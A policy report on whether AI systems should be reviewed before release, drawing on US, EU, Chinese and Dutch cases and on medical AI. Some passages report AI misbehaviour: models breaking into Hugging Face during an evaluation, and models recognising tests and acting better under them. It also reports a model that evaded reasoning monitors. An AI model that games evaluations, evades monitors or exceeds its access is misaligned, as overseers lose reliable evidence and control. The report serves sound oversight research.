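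*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

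Auditors have criticised the accord for leaving their role undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that rules would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless competitors. Both pieces come from people who sell audits and would probably benefit from stricter entry requirements. But they are right about the gap, because a three-week review by a company's former supplier could satisfy the accord as well as a year-long review by auditors with no ties to the company.

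The accord leaves room for later legislation. OpenAI had itself argued in June, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, that the world needs more than voluntary commitments. The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

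### Government testing before release

The US government also tests models itself. On 5 May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to hand over new models for evaluation before release. The center had already carried out 40 evaluations, including some with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to SenX AI (2026). Agreeing to a test does not by itself oblige a company to wait for the result or act on it.

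In early June Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to build a framework for vetting models before release. A draft had proposed a 90-day review, but Trump delayed signing it after industry objected, and the final order cut the period to 30 days, PPC Land reported. The resulting framework, which officials reviewed with four companies in August, is voluntary. Companies may submit a model up to 30 days before public release, and the threshold for which models count is classified, according to Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a company failed to submit a model that met the threshold.

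Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also welcomed it, with some criticisms. Warner also has a bill on testing before deployment. A law would be harder to abandon than a voluntary agreement, but a law that requires testing could block a launch only if it also set a pass mark and named someone to enforce it.

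### How Washington held up two companies' models

In the summer of 2026, the government had more power in practice than its voluntary framework suggests. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The restriction covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press. The department lifted it on 30 June (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

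While those controls were in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied and started with about 20 companies. The administration approved a wide release on 7 July, and OpenAI scheduled the public launch for two days later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

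This was only a request, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic's models. OpenAI had also rated the strongest version, Sol, below the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its own framework, so the government was holding back a model that OpenAI's rules allowed it to release. The government may not have caused the whole delay, because OpenAI had planned two more weeks of testing its safeguards with attacks before the launch, according to Fortune (2026).

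These cases show that a government can stop a frontier model quickly, even without a law written for the purpose. But the companies had no published standard to meet, no deadline for a decision and no clear way to appeal. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the restrictions as having few rules and little transparency. Export controls are also a poor fit because they limit who may have a technology and do nothing about an American who misuses it.

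The review missed a risk from inside the company. By the end of July, OpenAI had disclosed that Sol was one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. A decision about public access could not have prevented the break-in.

### EU approval and withdrawal

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider will not be able to sell a high-risk system until the system passes a conformity assessment. Most providers will do this assessment themselves. The rules start in December 2027 at the earliest.

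| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education, public benefits and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, if the provider fully follows harmonised standards | The provider or an outside body, as the provider chooses |
| The same biometric systems, if the standards don't exist or the provider doesn't fully follow them | An outside body |
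| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often an outside body |

The outside assessors, known as notified bodies, are mostly private companies that national governments have authorised. The provider chooses one and pays its fees. If one of these systems does not comply, the notified body must refuse the certificate, which blocks the launch, and explain why. The provider can appeal.

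The Act makes it harder for providers to shop around for a lenient assessor. A provider must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell each other about refusals. A public authority instead assesses biometric systems used by police or immigration authorities.

Probably none of this would apply to the benefits agency's face matcher. If the agency bought hiring software, the Act would cover it, but the provider could approve its own product.

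National authorities can also act after a sale. If a high-risk system breaks the rules and endangers people's health, safety or rights, the authority can order the provider to take action within at most 15 working days by correcting the system, withdrawing it from sale or recalling it from users. If the provider does nothing, the authority can ban the system. It can also demand changes to a system that follows the rules but is still dangerous. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose models. These powers can end a harmful release, but people may already have been hurt by then.

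### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has decades of experience in deciding whether products may go on sale. A company that makes diagnostic software usually takes one of three routes:

- **510(k) clearance:** the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. Most AI devices take this route.
- **De Novo classification:** the company has a new kind of device with low or moderate risk, and shows that general rules and specific controls are enough to make it safe.
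- **Premarket approval:** the company provides evidence, usually from clinical trials, that a high-risk device is safe and effective.

The FDA's review targets are 90 days for the first route, 150 for the second and 180 for the third. These exclude time spent waiting for a company to answer questions, so the whole process often takes longer.

Under the 510(k) route, a company may need to show only that a new program for reading chest scans performs about as well as an older one, which may itself have reached the market by the same comparison. Some software that advises doctors needs no clearance, as long as the doctor can check the basis of its advice.

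AI creates a further problem for regulators because developers retrain it after approval. If every new version needed fresh approval, a hospital might spend months using software with a fault the company had already fixed. In 2022, Congress dealt with this by allowing the FDA to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The plan describes the changes, the tests each change must pass and the risks each could create. A company might, for example, get permission to retrain its software on images from new scanners, provided the new version still finds at least 90% of tumours in a fixed set of test scans. If the new version finds only 88%, the company can't release it under the plan.

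The EU Act has a similar provision for changes that the provider described in its original assessment. The benefits agency's contract could likewise let the provider retrain the face matcher on more photographs of older people, as long as the rejection rate stays below 2% for every group.

### China's filing system

China has required approval for most public chatbots since August 2023. Under its interim measures on generative AI, a provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, regulators review the service and must accept the filing before the provider can launch it, so the official term "filing" means more than notification.

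The provider may assess the model itself or hire someone else to do it. A technical document that a national standards committee issued in February 2024 gives unusually exact pass marks:

- The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from political subversion to discrimination and commercial secrets.
- It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
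- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of ordinary questions, so a provider can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

The provider submits the results to the provincial internet regulator, which checks them and passes the application to the national one. By the end of March 2025 regulators had accepted filings for 346 services, so the system had not prevented companies from launching chatbots. We don't know how many applications regulators rejected or how many companies gave up.

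China's system shows that a government can set numerical tests for language models and make companies wait for the result. But many of the tests enforce censorship, and a high score is weak evidence that a model can't help build a weapon or escape its developer's controls. The measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so a company can use a far more powerful model internally without filing it.

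### Utah's prescribing pilot

In Utah, an AI system from Nolla Health has been issuing new acne prescriptions since 5 October 2026 in a state-approved pilot. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Oversight loosens in stages, according to Becker's Hospital Review. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews decisions after the AI has made them. After that, the physician checks a weekly sample.

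This gives the doctor a veto while the evidence is weakest. If the AI made no serious mistakes with the first 100 patients, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. After 500 patients without one, that upper limit would fall to about 0.6%, which may be acceptable for acne creams but would be far too high for a drug that can kill.

The stages Becker described depend on the number of patients. A stronger design would also depend on the results. For example, two serious errors among the first 100 patients would keep the requirement for a doctor's approval in place for another 100.

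### New York's abandoned release ban

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or by a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

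The developer would have judged the risk itself, without needing anyone's approval to launch. The state's attorney general could have sued for an injunction or for penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. To stop a launch in time, the attorney general would have had to learn about the danger, understand it and persuade a judge, perhaps within a few days. The ban would probably have worked better as a deterrent, because executives who released a model against their own staff's warnings would have left evidence for a later lawsuit.

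Critics thought "unreasonable" was too vague for a technology whose risks nobody can measure well. Courts often apply that word to new products, but usually after an accident, when they know what went wrong. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments replaced the ban with duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. From January 2027, a developer in New York will have to describe how it handles catastrophic risk, but the Act will not forbid it to release a model it has assessed as dangerous.

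### Should an auditor have a veto?

The case for a veto is that companies ignore findings that have no consequences. British police went back to a biased face-recognition setting after a laboratory had measured its bias. OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o although expert testers had felt something was wrong. On the day of the White House accord, according to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack both independent audits and clear decision authority. The accord addresses the lack of audits but not the lack of clear decision authority.

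A veto would also give the face matcher's provider a good reason to test enough older people before the audit, since it would know that the auditor could block the launch.

Liability is a serious obstacle to letting audit firms stop a launch. A firm that earns a few hundred thousand dollars from an audit can't pay for a $1 billion disaster if it approves the wrong model, and it might not survive a lawsuit from a developer whose product it wrongly blocked. It would have to refuse approval whenever it was in doubt, or get the developer to sign away the right to sue.

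European courts have already had to decide what a certifier must check, in a case about breast implants. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified the quality system of a French manufacturer, PIP, which secretly filled its implants with cheap industrial silicone. After the French regulator stopped sales in 2010, women sued TÜV Rheinland. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants themselves, but had to act on signs of a problem. Germany's top civil court then rejected one woman's claim, while a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. A law that gives AI auditors a veto should state what they must check and when they are liable. Otherwise courts will have to settle those questions, which took about a decade in the PIP case.

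There are also too few qualified auditors. Desai explains that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals understand a company's controls, but neither group is automatically qualified to assess a whole system. Even a good auditor may have only weak evidence, and a strict test of a small group can block software that is within the limit.

A veto could also make auditor capture worse. Developers already have a reason to choose lenient auditors, and they would have a much stronger one if a strict auditor could block a launch. The EU's ban on applying to more than one auditor at a time helps, but assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund, which made auditors more honest in Gujarat, would help more.

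Delaying a launch can harm people as well as reduce profits. If a new version of a model fixes a security flaw, users remain exposed to that flaw while an auditor takes two months to approve the release.

The best argument against letting private auditors veto a launch is that how much risk the public takes is a political decision. An auditor can estimate what share of older claimants the face matcher rejects, but someone accountable to voters should decide whether that share is acceptable in return for faster payments to everyone else. The cases of ignored warnings show that somebody outside the project needs the power to stop it, but not that this should be the auditor.

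### What a financial auditor can do

A financial auditor can't stop a company from doing business. But US companies listed on a stock exchange must publish audited accounts every year, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not accept accounts that the auditor has rejected or declined to give an opinion on. A company without acceptable accounts risks removal from the exchange, and its loan agreements may let banks demand early repayment.

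In October 2024 the accounting firm Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, which makes servers for AI, saying it was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". Super Micro's shares fell by about a third in a day. The company kept selling servers, hired another auditor and filed its accounts in February 2025, on the last day the exchange allowed. A committee set up by its board had found no evidence of fraud.

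The auditor's refusal to sign forced the company to answer in public, but did not let the auditor alone decide whether the company survived. The refusal had this effect because the law requires an auditor's signature and because investors and lenders rely on it. An AI auditor who refuses to sign today has much less influence. Under the White House accord, the company could hire another auditor, and the public might never hear about the refusal.

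### Powers short of a veto

An auditor could have the power to delay a launch once, for a fixed period, by giving written reasons. The company would have to answer each reason before its board made the final decision. This power is useful when evidence is missing. The benefits agency's auditor could delay the face matcher for 30 days while the provider tested another 900 people over 60, which would probably settle whether the group's rejection rate was above the 2% limit. The power is less useful when the company and auditor disagree about the risk, because the company could wait 30 days and then launch.

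An auditor could also refer the problem to a regulator, as US securities law already requires in some cases. If an auditor finds a serious illegal act and the company's managers and board fail to deal with it, the auditor must report formally to the board. The company then has one business day to tell the SEC, and if it doesn't, the auditor must do so. For a frontier model, the auditor could send its evidence to an agency that could hold the launch. No US agency has clear legal power to hold a launch, although the draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September would let the federal government block unsafe models.

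An auditor's refusal also matters when a system needs a licence or certificate. The law can require one, as the EU does for some products, or customers can insist on it. The benefits agency can do this without a new law by writing into its contract that it won't switch on or pay for the face matcher until an auditor of its choice has certified the error rates for every group.

For frontier models, referral to a regulator looks like the best of these designs. The auditor would establish the facts, and a public official would answer for the decision. The law would also need a default outcome if the official misses the deadline. For the benefits agency, that could reasonably be a trial at one office, with staff checking every rejection. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights should have to wait for the decision, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

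## Does review before release prevent harm, and what does it cost?

Review before release can prevent harm, but the evidence comes from individual cases and non-randomized comparisons of products. In Amsterdam, a live trial of welfare software revealed faults that three reviewers and an earlier round of tests had missed, and the city dropped the project. In the United States, hundreds of hospitals adopted a sepsis alarm before outsiders found that it missed most sepsis cases at one of those hospitals. The evidence on cost is weaker because the EU's rules for high-risk systems have not taken effect, so every figure for their cost is a forecast.

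### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which applications to investigate. It was supposed to flag fewer people and be right more often. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project together, using several versions of the model that the city disclosed.

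The model scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model that lets staff see how each characteristic affects the score. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

The city also did most of what guides to responsible AI recommend. *Researchworthiness*, the project's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, lists a data protection impact assessment and a human rights assessment among the checks. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte each approved the project.

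The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, did not. It first heard about the plan in autumn 2021, and its comments led the city to use fewer characteristics and to drop age. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It also argued that the software was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council could only advise, and the city went ahead.

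### The bias that the city found and corrected

The city then ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results by nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
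| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city had chosen the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. By the last measure, the model was less reliable when it flagged Dutch people.

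The team also measured its caseworkers' bias, which few organisations do before they replace people with software. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged more women and more Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western nationalities. It did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. The gap by nationality almost disappeared. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the last measure grew, and that the model became even more likely to wrongly flag parents, a group the city had not tested.

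### The live pilot

In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications over about three months, and this time investigators could act on the results. The model flagged more people for investigation than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at identifying applications that warranted it. Bias also returned, but in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

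Part of the failure was predictable, because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on those cases was likely to flag too many people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have fixed the over-flagging by raising the threshold, but it found no simple explanation for the reversed bias.

Chance may explain some of the gap between women and men. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a rate 22% higher for women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, but acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate.

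In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have struggled to justify a biased algorithm and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Which checks caught the problem?

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
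| Documentation | Let journalists examine the model, though the city could not fully reproduce its own results for them |
| Impact assessments | Identified bias as a risk but did not stop the project |
| Three reviewers | All approved |
| Participation Council | Warned of discrimination and asked the city to stop, but had no power to make it |
| Group test on earlier applications | Found bias against non-Dutch applicants and men |
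| Retest after reweighting | Missed the bias that appeared in live use |
| Live pilot | Found the reversed bias and the lack of any benefit |
| Stop authority | A politician ended the project |

The city caught the problem in the pilot because it had already decided what to measure and knew how its caseworkers performed. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) correctly describes a model that passed its tests and then failed in the real world. Without those tests, though, the city would have had nothing to compare the live results with.

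The welfare system was still biased after the city stopped the model. The city went back to caseworkers who, by its own figures, wrongly flagged more women and Dutch nationals, the same pattern as in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that the city had avoided dealing with this bias. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. It was still right to stop the model, because the model subjected more people to investigation and gave them nothing in return.

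### The childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority's search for fraud in childcare benefits shows what can happen when no check works. The authority used dual nationality as one indicator of fraud risk and wrongly labelled thousands of parents as fraudsters between 2004 and 2019 (DutchNews.nl, 2023). The Pulitzer Center's article reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused over six years. Heikkilä (2022) reported on Chermaine Leysner, a student with three young children, who received a bill for more than €100,000 in 2012. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, warned in a memo that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on it. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

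The contrast with Amsterdam doesn't show the effect of the checks alone, because Amsterdam built its model after the scandal, when officials knew that another failure could end careers. Fear of that may have mattered as much as any test.

Other Dutch cases suggest that reviewers often find a problem that nobody then fixes. GeoMatch is software that helps decide where in the country to house people granted asylum. An early report warned that some of its variables created "a high risk of discrimination", but the pilot went ahead, according to Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested its welfare-fraud model for bias against vulnerable groups. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, argues that closely examining the model's categories would have revealed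 its bias before the city used it.

In May 2026 a Dutch state commission urged the government to stop data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026). We can't tell from a handful of scandals how often such systems fail, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there is still little evidence on how public-sector AI behaves in use.

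### Recalls of medical AI

Medicine has more cases to study, because the FDA publishes lists of recalls and of the AI devices it has cleared. In a recall, a company may withdraw a device or correct it, for instance with a software update.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the two lists for 950 devices. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), many of them repeatedly. Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared by comparison with an older product. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjusting for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty. The US health department told Healthcare Brew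 (2025) that it could not confirm the numbers.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024 and found a similar pattern but a weaker link.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

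The threefold difference shrank once Ren and colleagues accounted for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapped almost completely. Whether the product included hardware mattered more. Hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as a scanner overheating, and companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of those that were software alone.

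Neither study shows that a clinical trial would have prevented the recalls, since careful companies may both run more trials and make better products. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a company can't recall a device for a fault that nobody has noticed.

Few companies have tested whether their AI medical devices help patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked only 34 of the devices to registered trials. Most of those trials measured accuracy, and three measured outcomes such as deaths or serious illness. The search relied on links in FDA documents, so it probably missed some trials, but even ten times as many would cover only a quarter of the devices.

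### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems, released a model that alerted staff to patients who might develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals installed the model, and no regulator had to clear it first.

Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. It missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it sent alerts for 18% of all stays, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. About one alert in eight was therefore correct.

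Epic tested the model before release but defined sepsis by hospitals' billing codes. The researchers considered that definition imprecise and of little use to doctors, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic and the researchers could both calculate their results correctly and still disagree about whether the alarm worked.

Later studies support the Michigan result. They use AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and found 0.65. Epic's models for readmission and end-of-life care also did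 worse than it had reported. Its model for deteriorating patients scored 0.79, almost exactly what Epic had found, so a developer's own tests can be accurate.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems, after each system had adjusted the model to its own patients. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the first version at all four. But when the alarm was set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The study also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, which began within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available.

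The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. Each hospital could find the right threshold by running the model on its own patients for a few months before turning on the alerts. The first version's failure is therefore mostly a reason to test locally before use, and only partly evidence that such tests have limits.

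### What tests before release cannot see

Even a good local test reflects only past claimants and their behavior. Claimants buy new phones, a recession brings in applicants who have never claimed before, and fraudsters learn what the software flags. Vadlamani and colleagues call this distribution shift, and it can make a model less accurate even if no one changes it.

People also find uses that the developer did not test. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Ren and colleagues found that 12 of the 43 recalled medical devices had reports of problems with how people used them, more than had reports of any other kind of problem.

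A system can look better in old records than in use when its predictions depend on what other people do. The first sepsis model counted an order for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. That is a good predictor in past records because doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection. On a ward, though, the resulting alert is for something the doctor already suspects.

Each update also makes the earlier evidence less relevant. The second sepsis model became a slightly different product at each health system that adjusted it, so a test at one is only a rough guide to how the model performs at the others.

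### Models that recognise a test

Some systems behave better when they are being tested. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. A language model may learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, because test questions often look artificial.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 prompts and conversation records came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on the same scale as the sepsis alarms, and people scored 0.92. Current models are much more capable and may well do better.

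Models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) altered models' written reasoning to make them more or less aware of being tested. The models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when they were more aware of it.

In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for its new model GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated, according to passages quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reported that it took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. The model may really behave better, or it may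 recognise simulations more often, and the scores alone don't show which.

The tests are still useful, because the developer learns something important if a model does something dangerous even after identifying a task as a likely test. A good result is weaker evidence, so developers should check it against tasks taken from real use and the model's behaviour after a limited release.

### The case for monitoring after release

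If tests miss so much, organisations could spend less on them and more on monitoring systems in use. Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to use new results from a live system to keep updating their estimate of the risk that it is breaking a set limit, such as a maximum error rate for each group. Amsterdam's pilot supports this approach, because real applications revealed what the earlier tests had not.

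But monitoring also misses some failures. If a fraud model clears an application, usually nobody investigates it, so the city may never learn of fraud the model missed. The benefits agency may likewise never learn about claimants who give up after three blurred photographs.

Faults can also remain unfixed for years after they are found. In Lee and colleagues' study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved when the research ended, 20 of them after more than three years. Epic released its improved sepsis model in 2022, but in August 2025 more than 100 health-care organisations were still using the original.

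Some harm can't be undone even if the response is fast, so monitoring may only record the damage. For example, an apology and compensation do not give back the years that parents in the childcare scandal spent in debt.

Monitoring also depends on work done before release, such as measuring caseworkers' errors, as Amsterdam did. A short test followed by a closely watched pilot may be enough for a system whose mistakes staff can quickly correct. A system that could cause deaths or leak face data needs stronger evidence before anyone is exposed to it.

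### What the EU's rules may cost

The European Commission estimated the costs of the AI Act when it proposed the law in 2021. The figures for quality management come from a study it commissioned.

| Cost | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements for a high-risk system worth about €170,000 | €6,000 to €7,000 |
| Checking that the system complies | €3,000 to €7,500 |
| Human oversight by the deployer | €5,000 to €8,000 a year |
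| Setting up a quality-management system from nothing | €193,000 to €330,000 |
| Maintaining the quality-management system | About €71,000 a year |

The first two items add 5% to 9% to the price of a typical system, which many buyers could absorb. Quality management is the bigger burden for small firms, because its cost depends little on how many products a company sells. Setting up the cheapest version would cost a start-up with one high-risk product €193,000, more than the product is worth, while a company with 20 such products would pay about €10,000 for each. The Act offers small companies a simpler technical file and lower assessment fees, but it can't remove all of this fixed cost.

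*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, estimated a much higher total of €31 billion over five years. It put the cost for a small or medium-sized business that deploys a high-risk system at up to €400,000. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study replied that Mueller had applied the cost of high-risk systems to AI in general, although the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk. They added that many companies already do some of the required work.

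The reply is persuasive about the €31 billion, but it doesn't help the start-up with one product. All these figures predate the final law and the 2026 amendments, and the technical standards that will determine much of the work are unfinished.

Proper trials are an expense on top of the paperwork. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, a review of published research, describes clinical validation as slow and expensive because planning, data collection and testing are difficult and require a lot of expertise. Amsterdam spent €535,000 building and testing Smart Check, less than a quarter of what the city had hoped to save each year. The pilot suggested that the system would not have produced those savings, so stopping early probably saved the city money too.

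### What drug approval teaches about delay

Delay can also hurt people, and economists have studied this most closely for medicines. After the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in many countries, Congress required in 1962 that companies prove new drugs worked. Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs then fell by more than half, with no clear improvement in how well new drugs worked, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. Critics replied that the decline had begun before the law and had also happened in other countries.

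From 1992, fees from drug companies let the FDA hire more reviewers and work to deadlines, which sped up review. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe lost no more than 56,000 years. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons.

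These results suggest that a government should pay for enough reviewers before it sets a short deadline. They also show why regulators may be too cautious. A patient injured by an approved drug can blame the regulator, but a patient who dies while a drug that could have helped is still under review usually doesn't know it exists.

The estimates of lives saved don't carry over to AI. Drug companies have to measure a medicine's benefits before they sell it, so economists can estimate the benefits lost to a year's delay. Hardly anyone has measured the benefits of AI medical devices, let alone those of a new general-purpose model. A drug also mostly endangers the people who take it, whereas a model that helps with a cyberattack can harm people who have never used it. The chemical in a pill stays the same after approval, while a developer may change its model every month.

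The benefits agency could at least estimate how a delay would affect claimants. It handles about 16,700 claims a month. Suppose the face matcher gets 98% of claimants their money three days sooner, while the other 2% wait an extra 20 days for a staff check. Delaying the launch by a month would then add about 49,000 days of waiting across the first group and spare the second about 6,700. Launching without the delay would mean less waiting overall, but someone who waits an extra 20 days may miss a rent payment, while many of the others would hardly notice the three days.

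The agency could open the service now to claimants under 60, because its test showed that their rejection rate was well below the 2% limit. It could keep checking older claimants' documents in person until it has tested the service on enough people in that group.
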